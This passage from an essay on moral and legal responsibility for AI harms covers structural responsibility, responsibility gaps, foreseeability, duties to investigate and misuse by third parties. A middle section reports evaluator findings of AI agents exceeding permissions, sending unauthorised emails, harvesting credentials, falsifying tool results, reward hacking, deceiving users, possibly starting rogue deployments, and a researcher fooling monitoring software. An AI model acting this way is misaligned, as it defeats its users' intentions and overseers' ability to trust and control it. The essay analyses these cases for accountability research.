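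Parts of the AI industry closely resemble Young's original case. Buddeberg draws on field research by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant among the people who label training data, many of them in East Africa and South-East Asia. The researchers found short contracts, very long hours and pay at or below subsistence. Few users of the finished products know that these workers exist.

Young's model fits misuse and misalignment less neatly. If a man uses AI to defraud pensioners, the liability model is adequate for holding him responsible. Young's model is more useful for addressing the conditions that make such harm likely. Suppose Alder and Birch each cancelled a test because they expected the other to launch first. Both can sincerely complain about competitive pressure. Under the liability model, that complaint is at most a weak excuse, but under Young's it is also a reason for the two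 companies, their customers and their governments to agree on terms under which neither company would lose by testing. Each company is still responsible for running its own test in the meantime.

Buddeberg also discusses the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that we share responsibility for noticing common problems and for making sure that somebody has the task of solving them. This addresses a gap in task-based theories such as Goodin's, which explains at length what follows from having a task but says very little about how people get their tasks. If nobody has yet been told to watch for a certain danger from a new technology, the only responsibility anyone has neglected is the shared one Apel describes.

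### Nussbaum's objection

Young thought that people who share responsibility for structural injustice aren't thereby to blame for it. Martha Nussbaum, in the foreword to Young's posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), objected that this position can't hold up over time. Suppose someone has a responsibility this year to help change an unjust practice, and does nothing. By next year, she has failed to do what she should have done. If we don't blame her for that and only remind her of her responsibility for the coming year, she can go on doing nothing for as long as she likes, and her responsibility would have no force.

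The objection is a good one, and it matters for AI companies, which would welcome responsibilities that always lie in the future. Young replied in part that people who do nothing can be criticised, even if blaming them tends to make them defensive. But criticising people for not doing what they should have done is hard to distinguish from mildly blaming them.

Goodin offers a better reply, although he wasn't writing about Nussbaum. He says that assigning people tasks makes no sense without holding them to account for how well they perform them, so every task-responsibility brings a matching blame-responsibility. We can accept this and keep what is most valuable in Young's theory, which is that people can acquire a forward-looking responsibility without having done anything wrong. They may deserve blame if they neglect it. A shopper who learns how a factory treats its workers isn't to blame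 for the years before she knew, but she may be to blame for ignoring it afterwards.

Someone may have to explain what happened before it's clear whether they deserve blame. Van de Poel and Sand call this being accountable, as distinct from being blameworthy. If you suddenly slap someone during a conversation, they may properly demand an explanation, even if it turns out that you had a seizure and they shouldn't blame you. Birch could similarly be made to explain its cancelled test to a regulator or a customer, and would deserve blame only if it had no adequate excuse.

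This reply works best where a few organisations have fairly clear tasks, and less well where a hundred million users each have a tiny share in some harmful practice. Goodin thinks people deserve less blame the less clear their task was at the time, and an ordinary user's task is usually very unclear. Nussbaum's objection therefore still has much of its force for users, which is a reason not to rely on their shared responsibility to prevent serious harm.

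### The responsibility gap

So far it has seemed possible to find someone to blame when a developer neglects its task. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines which learn will increasingly cause harm for which nobody can fairly answer. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. We may hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it and could know what it would do.
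2. A learning machine acts on patterns that came out of its training, and neither its makers nor its operators can adequately predict or control what it does in new situations.
3. So we can't fairly hold its makers or operators responsible for what it then does.
4. We can't hold the machine responsible, because it lacks the capacities that responsibility requires.
5. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody to hold responsible, even though it seems that someone should answer.

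Goetze illustrates the problem with a group of armed drones that mistake a mountain village for an enemy compound and fire on a girl who is talking to a friend by walkie-talkie. The programmers never imagined this situation, and the commander couldn't have predicted it. The drones have no sense of right and wrong, so scolding them would achieve nothing. Goetze adds that large teams design and operate such systems, which reduces each person's causal contribution.

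This last difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of many hands, predates machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a confusing display, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor investigation of early accident reports. Perhaps none of these failings would have been fatal alone. But several people could have acted differently, and the involvement of others needn't make any of them less responsible. Goodin gives the example of two lifeguards who watch a swimmer drown. Either could have saved the swimmer, so each is fully to blame rather than half.

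The second step is the most distinctive and the most doubtful. A developer may know that agents of this type sometimes delete files without being able to predict which file an agent will delete or when. Blame doesn't normally require knowledge of the particular event. Goetze notes that, on the usual view, it is enough that the person should have known such a result could follow. Alder could have known that, so there is no gap in its case. Cedar, however, looked carefully and couldn't have found the fault. If there is a gap, it is for harms like Cedar's, which are much rarer than the second step suggests.

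Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that responsibility gaps come in four kinds, with different causes. Suppose a city uses a model to check benefit claims, and a family wrongly loses its income as a result. A culpability gap arises if nobody involved did anything blameworthy. A moral accountability gap arises if the caseworker who followed the model's advice can't explain her own decision, and a public accountability gap arises if the city can't explain it to its citizens. An active responsibility gap arises if the engineers and managers didn't realise they were supposed to watch for such mistakes, or were unable or unmotivated to do so.

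Forward-looking responsibility can also have gaps. An active responsibility gap arises when people have obligations to act beforehand but are poorly prepared to meet them. This differs from a culpability gap, where the worry is that nobody meets the conditions for blame. Training, clearer instructions and more time could help people meet their obligations, but training them after the event cannot make a blameless person culpable for it.

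### Whether unpredictability defeats the duty to prevent harm

Someone might still argue that it makes no sense to oblige developers to prevent harm if they can't control what their systems do, because we don't ask people to do what they can't.

Van de Poel and Sand reply that hardly anybody has the power to *ensure* an outcome, since that would require being able to bring it about whatever else happened. They suggest that forward-looking responsibility may need only what the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call guidance control, which roughly means that the person's conduct responds to reasons and the outcome responds in the right way to that conduct. A developer that can watch a system, restrict it and withdraw it has this sort of control even without being able to predict what the system will do next. So the first step of Matthias's argument may be plausible for blame,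 but it is too demanding for prevention.

Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour a substance into a lake. Two portions are enough to poison it, so each person can truthfully say that the lake would have been poisoned anyway. It seems wrong to conclude that nobody is responsible, so van de Poel and Sand consider a weaker test, which requires only that the person's action makes the difference in at least one possible scenario. All three people meet it, because each would have made the difference if only one of the others had poured. Developers often say that refusing to release a hazardous model would be pointless because rivals are releasing similar ones. If the weaker test is right, that isn't enough to free them from responsibility. Van de Poel and Sand admit that the test may be too weak, but any acceptable replacement would still have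 to avoid the conclusion that nobody is responsible for poisoning the lake.

They go further and argue that people can reasonably take on a responsibility before they have control. Nelson Mandela and Greta Thunberg committed themselves to goals far beyond their power, then tried to increase their power to achieve them. Usually nobody can demand such a commitment. A developer is in a different position because it creates the danger itself. It would be admirable for a company to start safety research on a problem it can't yet solve, but much less admirable to release the dangerous product first and promise to gain control of it later.

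The philosopher Fabio Tollon argues that AI doesn't open a gap in forward-looking obligation. He considers two possible sources of such a gap. First, engineers serve employers, funders and the public at once, and may not know what they owe to each. This problem is real but not new to AI, since the scientists of the Manhattan Project also faced it. Second, AI systems are experimental, so their makers can't foresee all the consequences or always intervene after deployment. Tollon answers that people choose whether to deploy a system they can't control, so if lack of control is the danger, they are obliged to keep enough control or not to deploy.

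This answer seems right, and it puts the obligation at the moment when the developer still has most power. But it still faces the Collingridge dilemma, which Tollon discusses. A technology is easiest to change when we know least about its effects, and hard to change by the time we know more. He suggests asking early what a system will mean to the people who live with it, as well as trying to predict its consequences. For example, before any predictive policing software had produced a result, one could have asked what it would mean to send more police into districts they already watched closely. That is good advice for software with a known social setting, but it would have done less to reveal the flaw in Alder's agent, which someone had to find by testing.

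Forward-looking duties thus don't require anyone to be able to predict the particular harm or to find a culprit. Step four still applies to them, because a machine that can't understand an obligation can't have one. They also still require some means of acting, so a developer can't be obliged to recall weights it has already published. It can, however, be obliged to run its tests before publishing and to warn people if it discovers a danger afterwards.

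## What a developer can be expected to foresee

To guard against a danger, a developer needs some idea of what could go wrong, even if it can't predict the particular harm. In law, a harm is foreseeable if someone in the defendant's position ought to have anticipated it. Whether a harm passes that test depends on how we describe it, whose foresight we are judging, and what that person could have found out.

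### How to describe the harm

Suppose a thief uses a general-purpose model to imitate a gold supplier's emails. The thief writes to a jeweller's bookkeeper, claims that the supplier has changed banks, and collects £40,000 that the jeweller owed the supplier. Could the model's developer have foreseen this?

If the harm is described as "a crime", the developer could have foreseen it, but so could the maker of the thief's laptop, and the description is too broad to show what the developer should do. If the harm is described as "the theft of £40,000 from this jeweller by means of a false email about gold", only the thief foresaw it, and by that standard no developer would ever be careless. But a developer could easily foresee that someone would use its model to impersonate a business and redirect a payment. It could also guard against this, for example by looking for accounts that produce many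 such messages.

So the description should be specific enough to help someone choose a precaution, but no more specific. The jeweller's name and the sum don't belong in it, because no sensible precaution depends on them.

Courts have sometimes reasoned in a similar way. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024), by Sunayana Rane, describes a case in which a burning rat set off a gasoline explosion. The defence argued that nobody could have foreseen a flaming rat, but the court imposed liability because an explosion was a foreseeable kind of accident near gasoline, however it started.

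*A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) defines foreseeability more narrowly, as being able to predict "a specific harm or injury" when the system was created or sold. Read strictly, this might excuse the defendant in the rat case. It also leaves out anything the developer learns after the sale, which is reasonable for a toaster but not for a model that the developer runs on its own computers for years while customers use it.

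### Whose foresight, and with what knowledge

We should hold a developer to what it actually knew and also to what a reasonable developer in its position would have known. Using only one of these standards would wrongly excuse either a developer that knew more than a reasonable one would, perhaps because an employee stumbled on a flaw, or one that knew less because its staff were careless. A developer's position includes having the weights, the training records and, for a closed model, the means to study how people use it.

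*Operational Agency* (2026) notes that in product liability cases, manufacturers' internal risk assessments routinely serve as evidence of which hazards they knew or could have known about. In one case it cites, oil companies had acknowledged the risk of contamination in their own documents.

*Unsettled Law* (2024) asks whether courts should replace "foreseeable" with "known or knowable", since developers of generative AI can't foresee every harm. This would change less than it seems to, because a danger that a week of testing would reveal is knowable, and a reasonable developer could also have foreseen it. Under either wording, we have to decide how thoroughly the developer must look for dangers.

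### The argument from generality

A developer might argue that nobody could foresee what a general-purpose model will do:

1. Reasonable care means care against foreseeable harms.
2. People put a general-purpose model to uses that its developer never hears about.
3. The model learned its behaviour from data, so the developer can't work out in advance what it will do in a new situation.
4. So the developer can't foresee the harms that the model will cause or help people to cause.
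5. So the developer isn't careless if it fails to prevent them.

The second and third steps are largely true. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) gives several examples of the third. An image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves had learned to recognise snow, because most of the wolf photographs in its training data had snowy backgrounds. A model that Anthropic put in charge of an office vending machine stocked it with tungsten cubes. The same request can also produce different answers, partly because of how the chips do arithmetic and partly because of temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are.

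The mistake is in the fourth step. A developer can foresee a type of failure without predicting each case, just as a hotel can fit overflow drains without knowing which guest will leave a bath running. Variation between a model's answers doesn't prevent this kind of foresight either, because a tester can make the same request a thousand times and count the failures.

Rane discusses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg. Its software couldn't cope with people who crossed the road outside a marked crossing. Rane suggests the flaw might have been even narrower, for example if the training data contained jaywalkers but none with red hair. Nobody would think to test for hair colour, but every driver knows that people cross where they shouldn't. A precaution against that wider danger, such as braking for any large obstacle however the software classifies it, would protect red-haired pedestrians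 too.

Rane goes further and argues that erratic behaviour is itself a foreseeable risk of AI models, so the form it eventually takes shouldn't matter. This is correct, but "erratic behaviour" is nearly as broad as "a crime". Such a broad risk is a good reason to take precautions that work against many different faults, such as restricting what an agent may do without permission and releasing it gradually. It isn't enough reason to blame a developer for omitting a precaution that would have helped only against one strange fault that nobody had seen before.

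### Rane's paradox

The paradox in Rane's title is that ordinary people can't foresee harmful AI behaviour, while the developers who could find out about it have little incentive to look. We usually predict what other people will do by assuming they are broadly like us. When a stranger speaks fluently about medicine, we expect them to have some understanding of it, but a language model can produce the same words without any. Post-training may make this worse, because human raters reward answers that seem right, including the most plausible false ones.

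Rane concludes that consumers shouldn't be responsible for foreseeing what AI will do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) agrees that users often can't foresee an agent's decisions, since the agent may make hundreds of them after a single instruction. But it expects users' liability for negligence to become more relevant as the dangers become common knowledge. That seems right, since a lawyer who files a brief full of citations invented by AI can no longer plausibly claim to be surprised.

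According to Rane, developers of closed models have an affirmative duty to investigate how their models behave, record their efforts to correct harmful tendencies, and explain the results clearly to outsiders. To support this duty, Rane would have courts presume that a model behaves less predictably than a person and that nobody should use it for decisions that could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions with published analyses, independent tests on realistic uses, and data and code that others could check.

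It is odd to limit the duty to closed models. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model after its release, but by then the developer can't recall it, so the developer has even more reason to examine it beforehand.

Rane also exaggerates how little developers disclose, writing that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publicly reveal any testing of how their models could go wrong. OpenAI's card for Operator listed each of the agent's errors, and Anthropic has published far more than that. A weaker complaint, that developers have largely decided for themselves what to test and publish, is still fair.

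### When ignorance excuses

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) distinguishes conscious negligence, where someone foresees a risk but trusts that the harm won't happen, from unconscious negligence, where they never think of a risk that a prudent person would have foreseen. Criminal law typically punishes negligence only where a statute says so, and usually only when it is gross, so ignorance of a risk is a better defence against a criminal charge than against a claim for compensation.

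Ignorance should excuse a developer from blame for failing to prevent a harm only if the developer made a reasonable effort to find out. Cedar ran its test, so it has a good excuse. Alder and Birch cancelled theirs, so their ignorance results from their carelessness and can't excuse them.

A developer may also have an excuse if nobody had reason to look for a danger, but only until someone reports it. For example, once one company reports that its agents fake test results, every company that trains similar agents has a reason to check.

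### For and against a duty to investigate

If developers only had to deal with risks they already knew about, they would have a financial reason not to look for others. For example, a company about to release an agent that handles medical records might have to spend £100,000 to test it for leaks, with a one-in-fifty chance of finding a serious flaw that would cost £1 million to repair. Testing would then cost £120,000 on average (£100,000 plus a fiftieth of £1 million). If the company didn't test, it would pay nothing, because it would have no duty to repair a flaw it didn't know about. Testing would also create documents that an injured patient could use against the company, which is one reason Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage investigation.

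Under a duty to investigate, skipping the test would itself be a breach. American lawyers often decide how much care is reasonable with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

*Unsettled Law* recommends this formula for AI, although it states the inequality backwards. Suppose the leak would cost patients £20 million. A one-in-fifty chance of that is an expected loss of £400,000, which is more than the £120,000 that testing and repair would cost on average. The company should therefore run the test, even though it will probably find nothing.

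The main objection to a duty to test for dangers is that it has no obvious end. After any accident, someone can think of a test that would have caught the problem. Hand's formula helps because it compares the burden of a test with its likely benefit, both estimated before the accident. But the formula requires a probability of harm, and nobody may have a good estimate for a new danger. Developers therefore also need to do some open-ended searching. At Anthropic, for example, a test that wasn't designed to examine alignment revealed mildly concerning behaviour that the main alignment assessment hadn't led the company to expect.

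Looking for risks can also be dangerous or intrusive. To measure the worst that a model could do, Anthropic trains versions that refuse fewer requests, which would be useful to criminals if stolen. Searching for misuse can mean reading customers' conversations. These are good reasons to guard the test versions closely and limit who can read the conversations, but they don't justify leaving a widely used model unexamined.

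Small developers with little money to investigate possible harms can use other companies' published findings and share the cost of testing. They should look hardest for the most serious harms. A company that can't afford even this shouldn't release a model with dangerous abilities.

### What developers had recorded about misuse

The largest developers were already publishing accounts of misuse before 2026. OpenAI had been doing so for two years when it released *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) in February, with case studies of romance scams, other frauds and four covert influence operations. OpenAI wrote in the accompanying announcement, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), that these operators typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. They may also use several companies' models for different parts of the work, so each company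 may see only part of it.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) summarized the findings in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, reporting that 67.3% of the accounts had used AI for offensive tooling, such as writing malware. Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer separated the most dangerous attackers from the rest, and that how well they orchestrated the work mattered more.

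A broader Anthropic report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers operations from December 2025 onwards in seven areas of harm, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The trade publication CyberScoop highlighted an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing software exploits.

These reports are strong evidence of what the two companies knew, but they don't show how common misuse is, because they cover only the cases the companies detected. A ban may also follow an attempt that harmed nobody.

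Developers have tried to assess the dangers of the worst kinds of misuse before anyone attempts them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Biosecurity staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the internet group's 25%. But every plan contained critical failures, and the ratio was below 2.8, Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards. Anthropic applied those safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them.

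Anthropic didn't repeat this trial for its newer and more capable Claude Opus 4.6. It says it is hard to judge the real danger from such results, because experts disagree about how much practical skill a written plan can replace, and because testers use safer substitutes for the dangerous tasks. With its safeguards in place, it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new ones low, with substantial uncertainty.

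### What developers and evaluators had recorded about misalignment

By October 2025, Anthropic had published a practice assessment of misalignment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). In it, the company judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that its models' unauthorised actions would substantially contribute to a catastrophe.

The February 2026 report gave Claude Opus 4.6 much the same rating, after tests in simulated scenarios, some study of the model's internal activity, and monitoring of early use. Anthropic found no sign that the model consistently pursued dangerous goals, but did find that it sometimes took risky actions without asking. In rare cases it sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. It also collected login credentials aggressively and sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed.

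Anthropic also identified the main way it "could reasonably foresee" dangerous goals developing. In training, a model may learn to earn rewards through tricks instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, and the habit may then spread to other situations. Anthropic accepted that the model might have rare forms of misalignment that its tests had missed. It also listed developments that would cast doubt on its conclusions and so call for reassessment, such as a new model with at least five times as much reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards.

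METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published its first *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026. It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's summary of the findings in its *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

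METR also found that when a task was hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish it or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, and current models generally have to write out their reasoning to do anything that difficult.

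METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overstepping and deception, and in five the agent did something that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR used a Claude model to grade severity, so an Anthropic product helped judge incidents that often involved Anthropic's models.

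Eighteen of the cases came from METR's own evaluations, two came anonymously from companies, and 24 came from public documents. Anthropic had published 21 of those 24 and OpenAI the other three. Anthropic's count is higher because it had described more incidents in enough detail for METR to include them, so the counts don't measure how often each company's agents misbehave. A company that published nothing would have no public cases, however its agents behaved. METR also says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

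### What was foreseeable by mid-2026

Developers could foresee that people would misuse capable models for scams, influence campaigns and malware. OpenAI and Anthropic had published descriptions of these uses that were specific enough to guide precautions. Another developer, including one about to release open weights, can't excuse itself by saying that it kept no such records, since it could have read theirs. Developers could also foresee help with biological weapons as a danger to test for, although nobody could say with confidence how likely an attack was. They could not foresee the individual victims or the exact methods, just as the jeweller could not.

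For misalignment, any developer of agents could foresee that its agents would sometimes exceed their permissions or misreport their work when a task was difficult. A developer that heard of such an incident in the summer of 2026 might not have predicted the details, but it could hardly claim to be surprised that this kind of incident had happened. There was much less evidence that agents would seek lasting power. Still, METR and Anthropic had both described how an agent might begin to operate without permission, and METR had warned that this was becoming easier. That was enough to oblige developers to keep looking for such behavior, even if they reasonably thought a catastrophe unlikely.

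## Misuse: duties when another person does the wrong

Developers can foresee that people will use their models for fraud, but that doesn't by itself oblige them to prevent it, since laptop makers can foresee fraud too. In the earlier example, a thief used a model to trick a jeweller's bookkeeper into sending £40,000 to the wrong account. The developer could argue that it had no duty to prevent this, because the model has many good uses, the thief freely chose a bad one, and only the person who freely chooses to do wrong is responsible for it.

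Nobody disputes that the thief is to blame for the theft. But in the defence, that blame is the basis for a claim about what somebody else should have done beforehand, and each of the defence's premises is weaker than it looks.

### Many good uses

Manufacturers have long defended themselves in law by pointing to a product's other uses. *Rebooting Internet Immunity* (2023) describes an American copyright doctrine that protects manufacturers from some claims over their customers' copying if the product has substantial lawful uses. This doctrine shielded the maker of an early videocassette recorder from liability for its customers' illegal recordings. Wang and colleagues observe a similar general aversion to holding the makers of general-purpose systems liable for what others do with them.

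Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies* (2024), find it puzzling that a technology's good uses should cancel its harmful ones. They identify six factors that explain when the appeal to a technology's generality is persuasive, and use them to analyse generative AI.

Precautions against misuse often burden good uses along with bad ones. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) notes that kitchen knives account for at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. A manufacturer could prevent some stabbings by selling only blunt knives, but then nobody could cook with them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes the same point about computers and generative AI. A toaster can't design a bioweapon, but it can do little except make toast. No single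 method will block every harmful use of a flexible technology and also keep it flexible.

*The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) compares uniform restrictions to a tax on good uses, which society sometimes accepts. For example, strict rules on prescription narcotics do little damage because narcotics have few desirable uses, but the same rules would be much harder to justify if narcotics were also an important fuel or fertiliser.

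If this is why generality matters, it excuses a developer only from precautions that would burden honest users too much. Closing a known scammer's account doesn't stop anyone else from using the model to summarise a contract, so the model's good uses are no reason to leave the account open.

The comparison with knives also fails in several ways. A knife can't kill a million people, and *Dual Use Concerns* suggests reserving the label "dual-use" for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. A knife maker loses contact with the knife once it is sold, whereas the developer of a closed model handles every request and can sometimes distinguish criminal requests from legitimate ones. A model can also tailor its help to a particular crime, for example by writing the email that deceives a bookkeeper, while a murderer buys the same knife as everybody else. On the other hand,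 a general-purpose model has far more good uses than a knife, so a clumsy restriction does more damage. The appeal to generality is therefore fairly strong for a model of modest abilities that anyone can download, and weak for a closed model that gives detailed help with mass killing.

### A free choice

The best-known philosophical support for the claim that the thief's choice relieves the developer of responsibility is *Causation in the Law* (1959), by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They wanted to explain how courts and ordinary people pick out a cause from the many conditions without which an event wouldn't have happened. In one of their examples, a man drops a lighted cigarette in bracken, which catches fire. The fire is about to go out when a second man, acting independently, deliberately pours petrol on it, and the forest burns down. We say that the second man caused the forest fire,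 even though it wouldn't have happened without the cigarette.

Hart and Honoré hold that a later human act breaks the causal chain if it is free, deliberate and informed. The thief's act was all three, so they would say that the thief, not the developer, caused the jeweller's loss. Porter and colleagues use a broader notion of cause, which would count both the thief and the developer as causes.

Some people who misuse a model don't make an informed choice to do so. A twelve-year-old who gets a chatbot's help to break into the school's computers may have little idea of the damage this could do. A developer that lets children use its model can't rely on them to make informed choices, so it has a reason to check users' ages.

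AI agents raise a further difficulty. The man with the cigarette had finished his part before the other man arrived. But suppose a hacker tells an agent to break into a company, and the agent spends the next six hours doing so on the developer's computers. The hacker is still to blame, but the hacker's choice doesn't come between the developer's contribution and the harm, because most of that contribution comes afterwards. This is a realistic possibility. Ramakrishnan cites a Bloomberg report from February 2026 about a hacker who used Anthropic's Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data.

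### The duty to guard against someone else's wrong

Even if a wrongdoer's choice breaks the causal chain between the developer's conduct and the harm, the developer may still have had a duty to guard against that choice. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief stole the householder's valuables. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable. The thief acted freely and deliberately, but the decorator had a duty to lock the door in order to keep thieves out, so it would make no sense for a theft to cancel that duty.

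Hart and Honoré could accept this result, because they recognised that people can be responsible for providing an opportunity for harm as well as for causing it. But this responsibility depends on a prior duty. The decorator had charge of the house, while a passer-by who noticed the unlocked door would probably have owed the householder nothing in law. So a developer can't escape a duty to prevent misuse merely because someone else commits it. But the harm alone doesn't establish that duty, so critics must explain why the developer's position is like the decorator's rather than the passer-by's.

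The American legal doctrine of negligent entrustment is a useful test because it concerns people who supply dangerous things. Roughly, a supplier is liable for a resulting injury if they knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient was likely to use the thing in an unreasonably dangerous way. Suppose a drunk man walks into a tool-hire shop, says he is going to settle a dispute with his neighbour, and asks for a chainsaw. The saw works properly and the man has made his own decision, but the shop should still refuse because of what he has decided to do.

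Suppliers don't usually know so much about their customers. They may know that some are dangerous, but not which ones. Ramakrishnan quotes an authoritative summary of American tort law, which treats the retail sale of cars and guns as ordinary commerce even though sellers can foresee that some buyers will do harm with them. Courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers don't have to check whether a customer has a driving licence.

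A developer is usually in the car dealer's position, since it serves millions of strangers. It is in the hire shop's position once a user announces a crime or the developer's staff have traced a fraud to an account. An announcement has this effect even though no employee reads most conversations, because the developer decided to have software serve its customers. A hire shop that replaced its staff with a machine would still have to do something about customers who typed in their plans to attack somebody, though it wouldn't have to catch everyone who lied to the machine.

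The entrustment doctrine developed around physical objects and physical injuries, so a court might not extend it to a chatbot subscription or a stolen payment. It is still sound as a moral test, because the reason for refusing to hand over the chainsaw doesn't depend on its being a physical object.

### A coding lesson, a mailing tool and an announced crime

Ramakrishnan uses two hypothetical cases to argue against a general rule of strict liability for misuse. In the first, a model gives excellent, personalized programming lessons, and a complete novice learns enough from it to break into databases and then empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. In the second, a model makes it much quicker to send emails, which lets a criminal spread malware to many more computers. Ramakrishnan thinks it highly implausible that the developer should be liable in either case simply because it released the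 model.

That seems right, particularly for the teacher. During the lessons, nothing distinguished the future thief from thousands of other pupils, so the teacher could withhold the skill from him only by withholding it from everyone. The mailing tool is a little different because the developer, if it runs the service itself, can notice a new customer sending the same attachment to two million strangers and hold the messages until someone has checked them. This would delay a legitimate newsletter by perhaps an hour. So the developer shouldn't have to withhold the tool, but it should watch for abuse on that scale.

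Suppose a user tells a model that he intends to empty his former employer's payroll account and needs code to exploit a flaw in the company's payroll software, and the model writes it. The code is tailored to one crime, the user has stated its purpose, and refusing him would not have denied anyone legitimate help. Some users who announce crimes are joking or writing novels, but novelists rarely need working code. None of the reasons for excusing the developer in Ramakrishnan's cases applies here.

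*WildSEEK* (2026), which assesses how language models answer people seeking information, draws a similar line in its rubric for dual-use answers. An answer passes if it stays at a conceptual or defensive level, so that a criminal would still have to supply all the key steps. It fails if it leaves a harmful actor "measurably closer to their goal", even if it adds "use responsibly". This test works well for the payroll code but less well for the programming lessons. None of the lessons contains a key step of the theft, although the whole course brings the thief much closer to it.

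The test in *Blind Refusal* (2026) is instead whether someone could use the knowledge in an answer to do serious harm in a completely different context. The asker's honesty isn't decisive under this test. A payroll manager might have an excellent reason to ask about the flaw, but anyone who got hold of the working code could use it against other companies. A developer should therefore take precautions with the most dangerous and reusable knowledge even when the user shows no sign of bad intentions.

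### Ng's view that liability belongs to applications

The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng has argued that legislators should not regulate base models. He was opposing SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that would have made developers of the largest models potentially liable for very serious harms. The governor vetoed it. *Blenders Versus Bombs* sets out Ng's distinction between a technology, which is a tool that people can apply in many ways, and an application, which is a specific implementation designed to meet particular customers' needs.

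Writing in TIME, Ng gave the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker can't guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with it, so Ng argued that liability for the bomb would put the maker in an impossible position, and that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. As examples of the right approach, Ng cited a bill against non-consensual deepfake pornography, which the US Senate had passed, and Federal Trade Commission guidance on fake product reviews.

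Another researcher, Jeremy Howard, added that if the creators of general-purpose tools were liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make them (quoted in Willison, 2024). According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, this was a poor description of SB 1047, which placed duties only on developers using very large and costly amounts of computing power and exempted small businesses and academics. Howard's worry would be more serious for a law without such a limit.

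Ng is right that the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another, and that a company building a medical device knows things about its patients that the model's developer doesn't. Ng is also right that no developer can guarantee that its model won't be misused, but a duty of reasonable care doesn't require a guarantee. We can ask a motor maker not to deliver motors to someone it knows is building bombs, without holding it liable for every bomb that contains one of its motors.

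The analogy fails altogether when people can use a model to cause harm without an application built on it. A motor is no help to anyone until someone builds a machine around it, but a person who wants help with a biological weapon can ask a general-purpose model directly. If only whoever designed an application for the purpose were responsible, only the would-be attacker would be responsible here. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible, both as law and as policy, to hold that developers should bear no liability for enabling misuse, but leaves open how much they should bear.

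### Severity, added help and control

A developer's duty should grow with the severity of the harm, how much the model adds to what a wrongdoer could do anyway, and the developer's control over the particular use. Severity comes first because it determines how much inconvenience is worth imposing on everyone else. On this basis, Ramakrishnan calls for the most caution in releasing a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, less for one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, and less still for one that finds flaws in simple code.

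The model's contribution matters because refusing to repeat the warning on a bottle of bleach protects nobody. Control matters because we expect precautions from whoever is in a position to take them, as with the decorator. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on draft US government guidance, Schuett, Williams and colleagues similarly recommend varying developers' duties according to the risks and benefits they produce and their ability to comply with costly practices. By their estimate, at least 180 publicly released models already met the size criterion in the official definition of a dual-use model, though they thought few if any posed serious risks at the time. Imposing identical duties on the developers of all these models would have wasted much effort.

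We can adapt Learned Hand's formula to show how the considerations combine. Suppose that *b* people with bad intentions ask a certain question, that an answer raises each one's chance of doing harm by *p*, and that the harm would cost *L*. Suppose also that *h* honest people ask it, and an answer is worth *v* to each of them. The developer should refuse everyone only if

b × p × L > h × v

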